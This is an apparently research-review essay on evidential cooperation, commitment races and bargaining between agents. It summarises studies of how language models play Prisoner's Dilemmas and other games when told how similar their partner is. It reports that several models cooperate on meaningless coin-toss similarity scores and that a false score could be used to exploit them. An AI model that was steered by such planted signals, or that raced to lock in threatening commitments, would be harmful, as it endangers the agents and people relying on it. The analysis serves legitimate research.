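In the example of the two groups, the result depended on the ratio between two links. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that this ratio is probably low. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not. He thinks this is a reason to doubt that ECL should change what humans and early AI systems do, and probably what advanced AI systems do too.

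Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, gives a fuller version of the argument, though he later disagreed with parts of his essay and thinks DiGiovanni makes the case better. He argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents accept the same decision theory, process evidence in similar ways and have seen similar evidence. A person may reach a different conclusion depending on her mood or on who presented the argument to her. In his example, Alice after lunch is surely more likely to decide like Alice before lunch than like a randomly chosen cooperator from elsewhere in the universe, because the two Alices share a history, but a shared history also tends to produce shared values.

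This objection holds even when there are many agents. Nguyen and Aldred remark in passing that one's influence on exact copies is irrelevant to the decision, because they share one's values. In Treutlein's condition, however, the entire loss from compromising comes from those agents. Adding more agents increases the loss and the gain together. If equal numbers of agents share my goals and yours, however large those numbers are, the 0.7 compromise fails unless my link to agents like you is more than 3/7 of my link to agents like me.

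Smaller compromises can still be worthwhile at a lower ratio. Treutlein argues that an agent can treat uncertainty about similarity as part of its beliefs about the others' types, so a weak link has the same effect as a low *p*. In the square-root example, if Anna's link to agents with other goals is a tenth of her link to those who share hers, she should still give away about 1 percent of her resources, for a gain of about 0.5 percent. By contrast, Oesterheld told Nguyen and Aldred that he values acting on ECL about as much as multiplying the resources of agents with his values by 1.5 to 5. With two equally common types, even a multiplier of 1.5 would require a ratio of about 0.7.

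The best answer to the objection is probably that there are many more than two sets of goals. If a hundred others were each as common as Anna's, a ratio of a tenth would be enough for a gain of 41 percent, equivalent to doubling her resources. But she would have to split half of her resources among a hundred causes, with half a percent of the total going to each. Buhler's main complaint is that Anna cannot find out what those causes are. The goals of agents linked to her may not be typical of cooperators in general, since only agents with certain histories decide as she does.

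Nguyen and Aldred answer that the relevant decision can be very abstract. Anna might commit to benefiting the combined values of all the agents she cooperates with. They are optimistic that many different agents would think of this option, that such a commitment is possible, and that the agents are all in a reasonably similar position when deciding whether to make it. The decision is not specifically about suffering or art, so agents with different goals might well make it in the same way.

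A reader who commented on their list doubts the second and third conditions. An agent who intends to promote values other than her own may not do so later. When the time comes, she faces a particular choice with its own drawbacks, and her decision is evidence mainly about agents facing a similar choice. She could take steps now to make herself more likely to follow through, such as spending time among people with other values. But the more specific those steps are, the less her decision to take them resembles a distant agent's, and the commitment is most widely shared when it is too vague to act on.

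## When agents disagree about how similar they are

Anna and Ben may disagree about how similarly they decide. Suppose they play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. An evidential reasoner should then cooperate only if the probability that the other player will match her choice is above 3/4. Anna puts that probability at 0.9 and Ben at 0.6.

| | Estimated chance of matching | Expects from cooperating | Expects from defecting | Actually gets |
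|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 |

Anna cooperates and Ben defects, although both apply EDT correctly. If Anna had known Ben's estimate, she would have expected him to defect and would have defected too, for a payoff of 1. His estimate is also evidence that they are less alike than she thought, since similar reasoners would probably have made similar estimates. But knowing his estimate would only protect her from exploitation. They can get 2 each only if both their estimates are above 3/4.

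### Evidence about the link

Some disagreements arise only because the agents have different evidence. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* works out when evidential reasoners would seek more. In one example, Anna and Ben can each pay $1 to send the other $3, which is worthwhile if the evidential link between them is above 1/3. A test would show whether the link is 0.5 or 0.1. Anna puts the chance that it is 0.5 at 10 percent, and Ben puts it at 50 percent.

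Without the test, neither pays, because Anna's average estimate of the link is 0.14 and Ben's is 0.3. If both take the test and pay only when it shows a link of 0.5, Anna expects to gain 5 cents and Ben 25 cents, minus the cost of the test. Both should take it if it costs less than 5 cents. This assumes that Anna's decision to test is evidence that Ben will test too, even though they start with different beliefs.

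Anna and Ben could also bet on the result. If Anna pays after a high reading and Ben pays after a low one, she expects 17 cents and he still expects 25. Finnveden suspects that such bets require different priors, because agents with the same prior who know each other's estimates should not keep disagreeing.

One-sided links can also arise without anyone making a mistake. If Anna has already learned what Carol chose, her own choice gives her little further evidence about Carol's. Carol, who knows nothing about Anna's choice, can still treat her own as evidence about it. Suppose such links run in a ring from Anna to Ben to Carol and back to Anna, as they did for Alice, Bob and Charlie, and each person can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Anna should again help the person whose choice is evidence about hers, so she should send the $3 to Carol.

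Finnveden then supposes that each link is equally likely to be 1 or 0, and that learning the value of any one costs 10 cents.

| Anna's policy | Her expected gain |
|---|---|
| Pay Carol without checking | $0.50 |
| Pay Carol only if Anna's choice is evidence about Ben's | $0.15 |
| Pay Carol only if Carol's choice is evidence about Anna's | $0.90 |

If Anna checks whether her choice is evidence about Ben's, this is evidence that Ben will check whether his choice is evidence about Carol's. Half the time he will find that it isn't and refuse to pay Anna. If Anna instead checks whether Carol's choice is evidence about hers, Ben will check whether Anna's choice is evidence about his. He will then pay her exactly when her policy is evidence about what he does. Finnveden calls the conclusion "quite wild": an agent should find out whose choices are evidence about hers, and has no separate reason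 to find out whose choices hers are evidence about.

### Estimates that no evidence can settle

In these examples, a test can reveal the true link. Some decision theorists argue that there may be no true link between two complex programs. Anna's estimate of the link depends on what she thinks Ben would do if she cooperated and what he would do if she defected. She will do only one of these, so only one of the two predictions can be tested. If she is a program, the other prediction requires supposing that the program gives an output it does not give, which is the same kind of impossible supposition that FDT requires.

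Suppose Anna and Ben both defect, and each correctly expected the other to do so. Anna thought there was a 0.4 probability that Ben would have cooperated if she had, and Ben thought there was a 0.1 probability that Anna would have cooperated if he had. Since neither cooperated, the outcome can't show that either estimate was wrong. If both estimates had been 0.9, Anna and Ben would have cooperated, and that outcome would also have seemed to confirm their estimates.

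The embedded agents described earlier could also keep untested beliefs, but in that case Ben had a definite policy and Anna was wrong about it. Here, two agents could predict everything they can check equally well and still disagree about the link. They would have learned different rules of thumb for predicting how programs behave, and those rules need not give the same predictions for cases that never occur.

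One reply is that capable agents will probably converge on similar rules of thumb for predicting programs, because some work much better than others. This is convincing for near-copies, since any competent reasoner should expect them to act alike. It is less convincing for agents with different designs, because as programs become more complex, the number of counterfactual questions about their behavior may grow much faster than the number of answers anyone can check.

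Anna could also experiment by occasionally cooperating at random. But a random choice does not come from the reasoning she shares with Ben, so it is poor evidence of what that reasoning would lead him to do. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, quotes an example by Scott Garrabrant in which such experiments destroy cooperation. An evidential agent that learns from experience plays against an opponent that tries to imitate it. The agent's random defections do not coincide with the opponent's, so they bring high payoffs and the agent learns to defect. The opponent then learns to predict this and defects as well.

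If Anna and Ben could talk, they could compare how well their rules of thumb had predicted other programs, or combine what they had learned. They would still have to trust that the rules with the best record also work on questions they cannot test. Agents who cannot communicate must each rely on their own rules.

### Incompatible demands

Updateless agents choose a policy based on their prior beliefs, so they can also fail to coordinate if those beliefs differ. Suppose Anna and Ben have to divide 10 units, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. Each can either adjust their demand to what they learn about the other or commit to demanding 6 whatever happens.

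| | Ben is flexible | Ben commits to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is flexible | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Anna commits to 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of Chicken. Suppose Anna thinks Ben will be flexible with probability *q*, and that her choice is no evidence about his. She then expects 6*q* from committing and 4 + *q* from being flexible, so she should commit if *q* is above 0.8. If Anna and Ben each think the other will be flexible with probability 0.9, each expects 5.4 from committing and 4.9 from being flexible, so they both commit and get nothing.

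In a similar example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. Each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may lock in the demand before learning that the other has too.

A strong evidential link would prevent this, since Anna would take her own commitment as a sign that Ben was committing too. But an agent who expects the other to give way has a reason to make its decision independent of the other's.

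Being flexible lets Anna avoid a clash, but it gives Ben a reason to commit if he can predict that she will adjust. Ignoring what she learns about him protects her from this, but leads to disaster if he also ignores what he learns about her. The better policy depends on which agents she is likely to meet, which she has to judge from her prior. Learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore doesn't solve the problem, because her decision would depend on what she had learned, and Ben could exploit that dependence.

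Even thinking about Ben could weaken her position. If she works out that he will demand 6, her best response is to accept 4, and if he foresees this, he will demand 6. Each therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other, a situation known as a commitment race. The winners may not have the best judgement, and an agent that commits after very little thought may overlook something important.

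Defenders of updatelessness object that an updateless agent need not avoid information, because it can learn whatever it likes and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. This is right, and DiGiovanni grants that learning more could prevent some foolish commitments, such as one made only because the agent had not thought of a fairer split. But the earlier self still had to decide how to respond to the other agent's demand. If two updateless agents both decide to ignore each other's demands, they are still playing Chicken, and their priors may lead each to expect the other to give way.

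### Repairs for clashing demands

One proposal is to insist on a fair share and sometimes refuse anything less. If Ben demands 6 of the 10, Anna accepts the remaining 4 with a probability just below 5/6. Ben then gets slightly less than 5 on average, so he gains nothing by demanding more than half.

This works if Ben chooses his demand in response to her policy. But if he has already committed to 6, they both get nothing about one time in six, and Anna averages about 3.3 instead of 4. DiGiovanni points out that Anna avoids letting her policy depend on Ben's, so she can't be confident that he lets his depend on hers. A reader objected that an agent might ask for a fair share because it expects most others to refuse unfair demands. DiGiovanni replied that an agent making a high demand can reason the same way, expecting others to see its commitment and make compatible demands.

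Another approach keeps the agents' demands the same but reduces the harm when those demands clash. A "safe Pareto improvement" is a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two countries that disagree about what counts as fair could bargain as they otherwise would, but agree that if the talks fail, they will simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting.

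The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version in which no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. If Anna and Ben both demanded 6, each would still get at least 4. The Center expects advanced AIs to use such arrangements by default, but worries that earlier commitments could rule them out.

The arrangement also makes high demands less risky, so Ben might demand more because Anna has agreed to it. She would therefore want proof that he would have made the same demand if she had refused. This is even harder to verify than what he will do, because it concerns a situation that did not arise. Anna and Ben might also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem.

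### Agents built separately

Suppose two developers, Anna and Ben, separately train agents until each plays fairly with copies of itself. The two agents then meet in a repeated game of Chicken in which Anna has more at stake. When Anna's agent gives way, she gets −1.5 and Ben gets 2. When Ben's agent gives way, he gets −1 and Anna gets 5. If the agents take turns giving way, Anna averages 1.75 per round and Ben averages 0.5. If Anna's agent gives way twelve times for every seven times that Ben's does, both average about 0.9.

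Each pattern could reasonably be called fair, and each can be an equilibrium if the agents punish departures from it. But an agent trained on one pattern would punish an agent trained on the other for cheating. Neither developer would discover this by testing its agent against copies of itself.

Agreeing on what is fair would not be enough if the agents also had different priors. Suppose Ben threatens to do 10 units of damage to Anna unless she gives him 4. He might be bluffing, so she should give in only if she thinks the probability that he has committed to carrying out the threat is above 0.4. If he can commit, he will do so only if he expects her to give in.

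Ben assumes that Anna puts the chance at 0.5, but she puts it at 0.3. He therefore binds himself, she refuses, and he carries out a threat that leaves them both worse off. This would not happen if both used the same figure and knew it, because Anna would pay if the figure were above 0.4, and Ben would not bind himself if it were below 0.4. Game theorists usually assume that players have a common prior, but agents built separately have no obvious reason to share one.

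The developers could agree in advance on how their agents should estimate such probabilities from public information. This would work better than averaging estimates reported by the agents, because Anna would gain by understating hers.

Capable agents might still come to bargain the same way without such an agreement, but DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt it. Agents may face important negotiations before they are very good at negotiating. Even if two agents accept the same decision theory, they can represent a problem differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts in their calculations.

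There is no obvious best way to bargain that all agents would discover, because how well a method works depends on the opponent. An agent whose opponents have mostly given way will learn different habits from one whose opponents have mostly held firm. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the players at least agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.

DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. High demands are riskier than fair ones because fewer agents will accept them. He argues only that avoiding conflict is not guaranteed, and the examples above support that claim.

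### When it pays to hide what one knows

In most of the cases so far, nobody was hiding the information that the agents lacked. But agents with conflicting interests often gain by hiding or misstating what they know. When all the agents have the same goals, none of them gains by misleading the others, though they can still suffer from the unilateralist's curse if they act on separate judgements.

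Suppose Anna owns a painting that is worth *c* to her and *v* to Ben. Each knows only their own figure, and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. They should trade whenever *v* is higher than *c*. But Anna gains by exaggerating *c*, and Ben gains by understating *v*.

Suppose Anna and Ben write down prices at the same time and trade halfway between them if Ben's offer is at least as high as Anna's asking price. In one equilibrium, Anna asks for two thirds of her value *c* plus $25, and Ben offers two thirds of his value *v* plus $8.33. If the painting is worth $40 to her and $60 to him, she asks for $51.67 and he offers $48.33. They don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of $50. In this equilibrium they trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least $25, so they miss about 44 percent of the trades that would have benefited both.

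A cleverer procedure can't fully solve this. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade if all of the following hold:

- The buyer's and seller's values are independent, and each knows only their own.
- The ranges of possible values overlap, so neither can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile.
- Both take part voluntarily and act in their own interest.
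- Nobody else subsidises the trade.

In the painting example, the procedure can charge Ben only $40, the lowest value he could have reported and still got the painting. Otherwise he would have a reason to understate his value. It must pay Anna $60, the highest value she could have reported and still sold it, so that she has no reason to exaggerate. Someone else would have to provide the $20 difference.

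### Conditional disclosure

If Ben could prove that the painting was worth $60 to him, and Anna could prove that it was worth $40 to her, they could solve the problem by trading at $50. But an agent may refuse to give proof that the other agent could use against it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries are close to war over a territory worth 1.

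War reduces each country's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, so its expected payoff from fighting is 0.5 or 0.1. Country 1 thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the army is strong. If it offers half the territory, country 2 always accepts and country 1 keeps 0.5. If it offers only 0.1, a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights, which gives country 1 an average of 0.75. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer, and war follows whenever the army is strong.

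If country 2 has a strong army, it would like to let inspectors in to prove it. Ordinarily, strong countries would do this, and others would take a refusal as a sign of weakness. But here the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. Country 1 won't attack while it has to guess which of two locations is the weak one, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out.

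DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side make its disclosure conditional on the other's commitments. For example, country 2 could agree to admit inspectors only if country 1 has committed not to attack the weak point and to offer 0.6 to a strong country 2 and 0.1 to a weak one. A strong country 2 would then get 0.6 instead of 0.5, and country 1 would average 0.775 instead of 0.75. A weak country 2 would still get 0.1.

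They prove that such commitments can support any achievable outcome, including any efficient one, that gives every player, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect if the others tried to hold its payoff down. If a player deviates, the others can punish it by withholding their own information. Honest reporting doesn't have to be in each player's interest for the proof to work, because disclosures are verified and no player can pretend to be a different type.

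DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe programs that could carry out the scheme. Each program normally discloses its information and cooperates only after checking that the others would do the same. To avoid checking each other forever, the programs sometimes disclose and cooperate without checking. If they do so with a probability of 1 percent, a player could gain at most about 2 percent of the highest possible payoff by submitting a different program.

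Besides honesty, this scheme requires that the players can read each other's commitments, confirm that the programs they read are the ones that will act, and prove their private information. Reading a program might also reveal secrets that its owner has not yet agreed to disclose. The paper suggests putting copies of the agents in a sealed box, where they inspect each other and report only the resulting decisions. The box deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on a secret.

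DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that neither current AI systems nor human institutions can do all of this. Anna and Ben cannot inspect each other at all, so each can only make claims that the other has no reason to believe.

### Which failures better information would cure

If Anna had reliable information about how Ben decides, she would not cooperate with him when he only seems to be like her. If they had proof of what the painting is worth to each of them, they could trade whenever both stood to gain. If they shared a method for estimating probabilities, Ben would not misjudge Anna's beliefs and carry out his threat as a result. In each case, a trustworthy source could provide what the agents lack, although they may need protection before they agree to disclose it.

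More facts would not settle a disagreement about what a program would do if it gave an output it never gives. They also would not show which of two fair patterns to follow. The developers need a convention for that before their agents meet.

Incompatible demands are harder to classify. If Anna learned that Ben had already committed to 6, she could avoid a clash by taking 4. So Ben would want to commit first and let her find out, and Anna might prefer to commit before she could learn anything about him. Better information helps them only if it arrives before either has committed and neither can gain by ignoring it.

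## What language models do when they cannot see the other's choice

Developers often build their agents on the same few language models, so two agents working for different people may decide in much the same way. Kundu and colleagues point out that users have a reason to pick one of the few most capable models. Even models from different developers can behave alike, because their training data overlaps.

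Two such agents are rarely exact copies, since they would need the same model, surrounding software and instructions. Even then they could act differently, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Two copies given the same prompt have the same probability of cooperating, but each samples its answer independently. If that probability is one half, they match only half the time. A copy's own choice is therefore mainly evidence about how likely such copies are to cooperate, much as the choice of Neal's embezzler was evidence about embezzlers in general.

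### Defection by default

Tewolde and colleagues had six models play four social dilemmas once each, including Anna and Ben's Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points and gave it no information about its partner. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step first, and almost none of their explanations mentioned trust or the common good. On average, the six models got only 7 percent of what they could have gained by all cooperating instead of all defecting.

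Models differ much more when they play the same partner repeatedly. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano 1.5 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, as a player would if it cooperated only to get better results in later rounds.

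### Adding a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues returned to the single game, but now told the model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. They gave the similarity as a percentage, such as 70 percent, and explained that it meant how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also told the model that both agents were independently trying to maximise their own points and that the other agent saw the same information. They tried eleven scores from 0 to 100 percent on nine models, ten times each.

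| Model | What happened as the score rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from defecting to cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Switched gradually from defecting to cooperating |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also went from always defecting to always cooperating |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, then fell back to 0 |
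| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both actions at every score and cooperated slightly more as it rose |

The six models in the first three rows always defected at a score of 0 and began to cooperate fully between 60 and 80 percent. The similarity equilibrium, which treats the score as the chance that the other player would match a change in choice, puts the threshold at 50 percent. Gemini came closest to this when set to reason at greater length, when it switched sharply to cooperation at about 50 percent.

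The researchers also raised what a cooperator gives the other player from 2 to 5 or 10, which lowered the predicted threshold to 20 or 10 percent respectively. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then began cooperating almost fully at scores between 10 and 30 percent. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 does not change the predicted threshold, and it made no real difference to what the models did. This is good evidence that these three models were comparing expected payoffs and not just responding to a friendly-sounding word.

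The wording still affected some models. When the prompt described the agents as "30 percent different" instead of "70 percent similar", Gemini's choices hardly changed, but Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt merely stated that someone had computed a score but could not display it.

### The reasons models give

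Most of the models explained their reasoning before they answered. Kundu and colleagues had another language model check these explanations for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important justification for every model at every score. Arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of explanations. Few explanations showed concern for the players' total payoff.

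The explanations also show that models interpreted the score in different ways. Most often, they took it as the chance that the other agent would copy their choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. This gives a threshold of 50 percent, the same as in the similarity equilibrium. Qwen did this calculation at a score of 40 percent and defected. In one answer, Claude Haiku instead assumed that the other agent would make the opposite choice if it did not copy. At a score of 80 percent, this made cooperating worth 1.6 and defecting worth 1.4. This interpretation raises the threshold to 75 percent, so the two interpretations may explain some of the spread between models.

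GPT-5.4 mini drew the opposite conclusion from a score of 100 percent. It reasoned that defecting is dominant and that an agent who thinks the same way will see this too, so both will defect. Claude Haiku sometimes argued this way too, which may be why it stopped cooperating at the highest scores. Both models understood the score and accepted that the agents would choose alike, but they rejected Hofstadter's next step, as a defender of the dominance argument would.

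A model's written explanation may not describe what produced its choice, and the model that labelled the explanations could have mislabelled some. The tests with different payoffs are stronger evidence because they show what changes the models' behaviour, regardless of how the models explain it.

### Other games

The score had less effect in the three-player public goods game. Gemini contributed at high rates when the score was 60 percent or higher. DeepSeek and Gemma contributed no more than 42 percent of the time at any score, and Claude Haiku never contributed.

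Kundu and colleagues suggest that a score of 50 percent for each of two partners leaves only a 25 percent chance that both will follow. That would be a good reason for caution if contributions helped only when everyone contributed. But each contribution in this game helps on its own, so the predicted threshold is again 50 percent. The explanation also can't account for what happened at a score of 100 percent, where everyone would follow. The models are probably worse at reasoning about several partners than about one. Tewolde and colleagues also found public goods games especially difficult for models.

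In the Stag Hunt, most models hunted stag without a score, and low scores made them less willing to take that risk. In Chicken, most models swerved about 90 percent of the time without a score, and almost any score made most of them swerve more often. Claude Haiku was an exception and swerved between 70 and 90 percent of the time at scores below 80 percent. At a score of 0, Gemini also swerved only 70 percent of the time, and Gemma never swerved. The reasoning at that score was that a completely different agent would not choose the same action, so going straight was safe. But a score of 0 could equally mean that the other agent's choice is unrelated to one's own, in which case going straight risks a crash.

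### Scores that mean nothing

A similarity score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence about what the other agent will do. To test whether models take this into account, Kundu and colleagues told them where the score supposedly came from. The ten sources included moral dilemmas, a personality test, a questionnaire about career interests, and the agents' own choices in the same game. Two of the sources were random. For these, the prompt said that an outside process had tossed a coin or rolled a die for each agent, that the agents' own answers did not count, and that the score was the share of results that matched. It also told the models to think hard about how much the source mattered.

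The source of the scores made little difference. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated on high scores even when they came from coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified such scores as meaningless, but when the score was 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent. Kundu and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

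This weakens the case that the earlier results show sound evidential reasoning. A model can correctly work out what a strong link between two choices implies without checking whether the link exists. Anyone who could give such a model a false score could make it cooperate and then exploit it.

### How much measured similarity achieves

The scores so far were invented, but Kundu and colleagues next computed real ones for five models from their answers to 150 questions on each of four tests. On a personality test, a set of moral dilemmas and a set of decision theory problems, the models agreed often enough to score at least 62 percent. They agreed much less on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

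The researchers also let each model judge for itself how similar another model was to it, after reading the other's answers, explanations or both. The models usually judged each other to be very similar, even on the hard exam. Reading explanations raised the ratings, perhaps because many models explain their answers in a similar style.

The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma with these scores. Measured as a share of the gain from moving from universal defection to universal cooperation, the results can be compared with those for the four mechanisms Tewolde and colleagues tested.

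| What the players have | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Reputation: new partners each round, with their records and those of their past partners | 23% |
| Reputation: new partners each round, with only their own records | 32% |
| Repetition: the same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% |
| Mediation: a third party who can choose for players, following a public plan | 70% |
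| Contracts: agreed payments that depend on what each player does | 80% |
| Similarity computed from answers | 2% to 73%, depending on the test |
| Similarity judged by the models | 40% to 80% |

At its best, a similarity score did as well as contracts, although it enforced nothing and gave the players no later rounds in which to retaliate. But the comparison favors the similarity score, because its figures come only from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best. The other figures are averages over four dilemmas. The two studies also used different models.

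In this game, the share of the possible gain equals the share of cooperative choices. If GPT-5.4 mini always defected, as it had at every invented score, the five models could achieve at most 80 percent. To reach that, the other four would have had to cooperate every time, including with GPT-5.4 mini, which would then get 3 while its partner got nothing.

This could become a serious problem if users switched to whichever model earned the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated such switching, and cooperation rose to nearly 100 percent under repetition, mediation and contracts. With a similarity score, a model that defects but still answers a personality test like the other models would earn more than its partners and probably spread. As in the difference game, the score can discourage defection only if defecting lowers the score.

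### Shared identity or shared reasoning

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) tested whether models cooperate with copies of themselves because of evidential reasoning or something like loyalty to their own kind. The experiments varied whether the other player was the same model and whether its choice would be correlated with the model's own. Across seven models and more than 200,000 decisions, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the other player's choices were correlated with their own. Cooperation depended on whether the model expected the other player to reach the same conclusion, as evidential reasoning predicts.

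Za and Kundu's results are consistent with each other, but neither study found a way of deciding that all models share. Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" made some families of models behave in opposite ways. A model's behaviour in 5 to 10 trial scenarios explained, on average, about half of the variation in its behaviour in new ones. A developer who wants to know how a particular agent will treat its copies therefore has to test that agent with the instructions it will receive.

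### Matching and differing

The best joint outcome sometimes requires copies of a model to choose the same action and sometimes requires them to choose different ones. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on both kinds of game. The researchers told each model that the other players were copies of it and asked it to maximise its own reward. The copies could not communicate and played only once. The researchers changed the order of the action labels so that copies could not appear to coordinate by always picking the first option. They ran about 53,000 games.

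Each result received a score from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best. A score of 0 meant the payoff of the worst equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection.

Of the two large commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, but only between 0.47 and 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game and the Battle of the Sexes. The other eleven were smaller models that anyone can download. Most scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and two reached 0.7 to 0.9 in the Stag Hunt and the public goods game. Larger models did not consistently score higher than smaller ones.

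Several small models did very badly in games that reward copies for choosing different actions. Three versions of Google's Gemma scored below −0.5 because their copies kept choosing the same action. Sinishaw and colleagues explain that copies with the same information have nothing to break the tie. But GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games, which two copies could hardly achieve if they saw exactly the same thing. The researchers queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so the successful ones probably used their player numbers to choose differently, as Dai's numbered copies do.

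Good results in the matching games are harder to interpret. Sinishaw and colleagues compared the models' payoffs with an equilibrium payoff, not with what the same models earn against an unknown partner. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, most models chose stag without any information about similarity, so a high score in the Stag Hunt may have little to do with facing a copy. Scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma are more informative because newer models usually defect against unknown partners. However, Tewolde and colleagues tested different models with a different prompt.

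The eleven small models also played in two teams of two or three, where copies on both sides had to coordinate. With two actions, every model scored above 0 in a game where each team had to reach a target number of contributors, but most scored below 0 in a game that rewarded the teams for acting alike. With three actions, nearly all the scores fell below 0. The number of actions had made little difference in two-player games, but a team member has to predict how its teammates will split between the actions, which is harder than matching a single partner.

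### Inferring similarity from past behaviour

Agents may also work out for themselves how similar they are. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk et al., 2026) reports that agents built on foundation models consistently reached stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. The paper explains this with the embedded equilibrium, in which an agent treats its own deliberation as evidence about similar agents.

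Before deciding, their agents saw either a complete record of their past games with each other or a record of how each had played against the same scripted characters, according to Kundu and colleagues. Such records are better evidence of similarity than a percentage alone, but an agent might also learn from them that its partner tends to cooperate, which is different from learning that the partner would change its choice if the agent changed its own. Kundu and colleagues showed their models only a number to separate the two.

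### What models say about decision theory

Researchers have also asked models directly about problems like Newcomb's. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark DTBench contains 537 multiple-choice questions, written mostly by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have correct answers, for example about what a given theory recommends, and random guessing gets 40 percent of them right. The other 130 test attitudes, for example about what an agent should do in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy that chooses later without seeing the agent's choice.

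More capable models tend to give more evidential answers. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports a 2024 finding by Oesterheld and colleagues that models that did better on general tests were also more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. In another researcher's test in June 2025, every model took one box. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report published with the model, which similarly found that greater capability went with more favourable attitudes to EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, includes a decision theory evaluation in its assessment of whether the models behave as intended.

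Some of the attitude questions also measure other things. Emery Cooper, one of the benchmark's authors, discussed Opus 4.7's results in a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. In one question, an AI assistant notices that a program it is checking will produce an agent that follows CDT more than EDT, and Opus had to decide whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus answered "no" all four times, which counts as a CDT answer, although someone who favours EDT could easily give the same answer. Cooper listed 16 questions of this kind on which Opus did not fully give the EDT answer, so its score probably understates how far it leans towards EDT.

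The benchmark also reveals little about which alternative to CDT a model prefers, because EDT and FDT agree on most of the relevant questions. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both chose FDT in all 100 attempts when asked directly which decision theory is correct.

These results don't show that models discover the right theory as they become more capable. Their training texts include Hofstadter's argument and decades of debate about Newcomb's problem, and developers' further training may favour some answers. In one explanation from a game against its copy, Kimi K2.6 mentioned Hofstadter and wrote that many puzzles of this kind are designed to elicit cooperation. A model that reasons this way may be guessing the purpose of the test, and could act differently in a real negotiation that doesn't resemble a textbook example.

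### Training can teach defection

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which researchers trained Kimi on Prisoner's Dilemmas against itself. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Every payoff was 1 lower than in Anna and Ben's game, so each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected.

The model answered each problem 16 times, and the researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. A cooperating answer is scored against seven cooperating and eight defecting answers, and averages about −0.07. A defecting answer is scored against eight cooperating and seven defecting answers, and averages about 1.07. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though the model's average payoff would be higher if all its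 answers cooperated. Neal made the same point about embezzlers paired at random.

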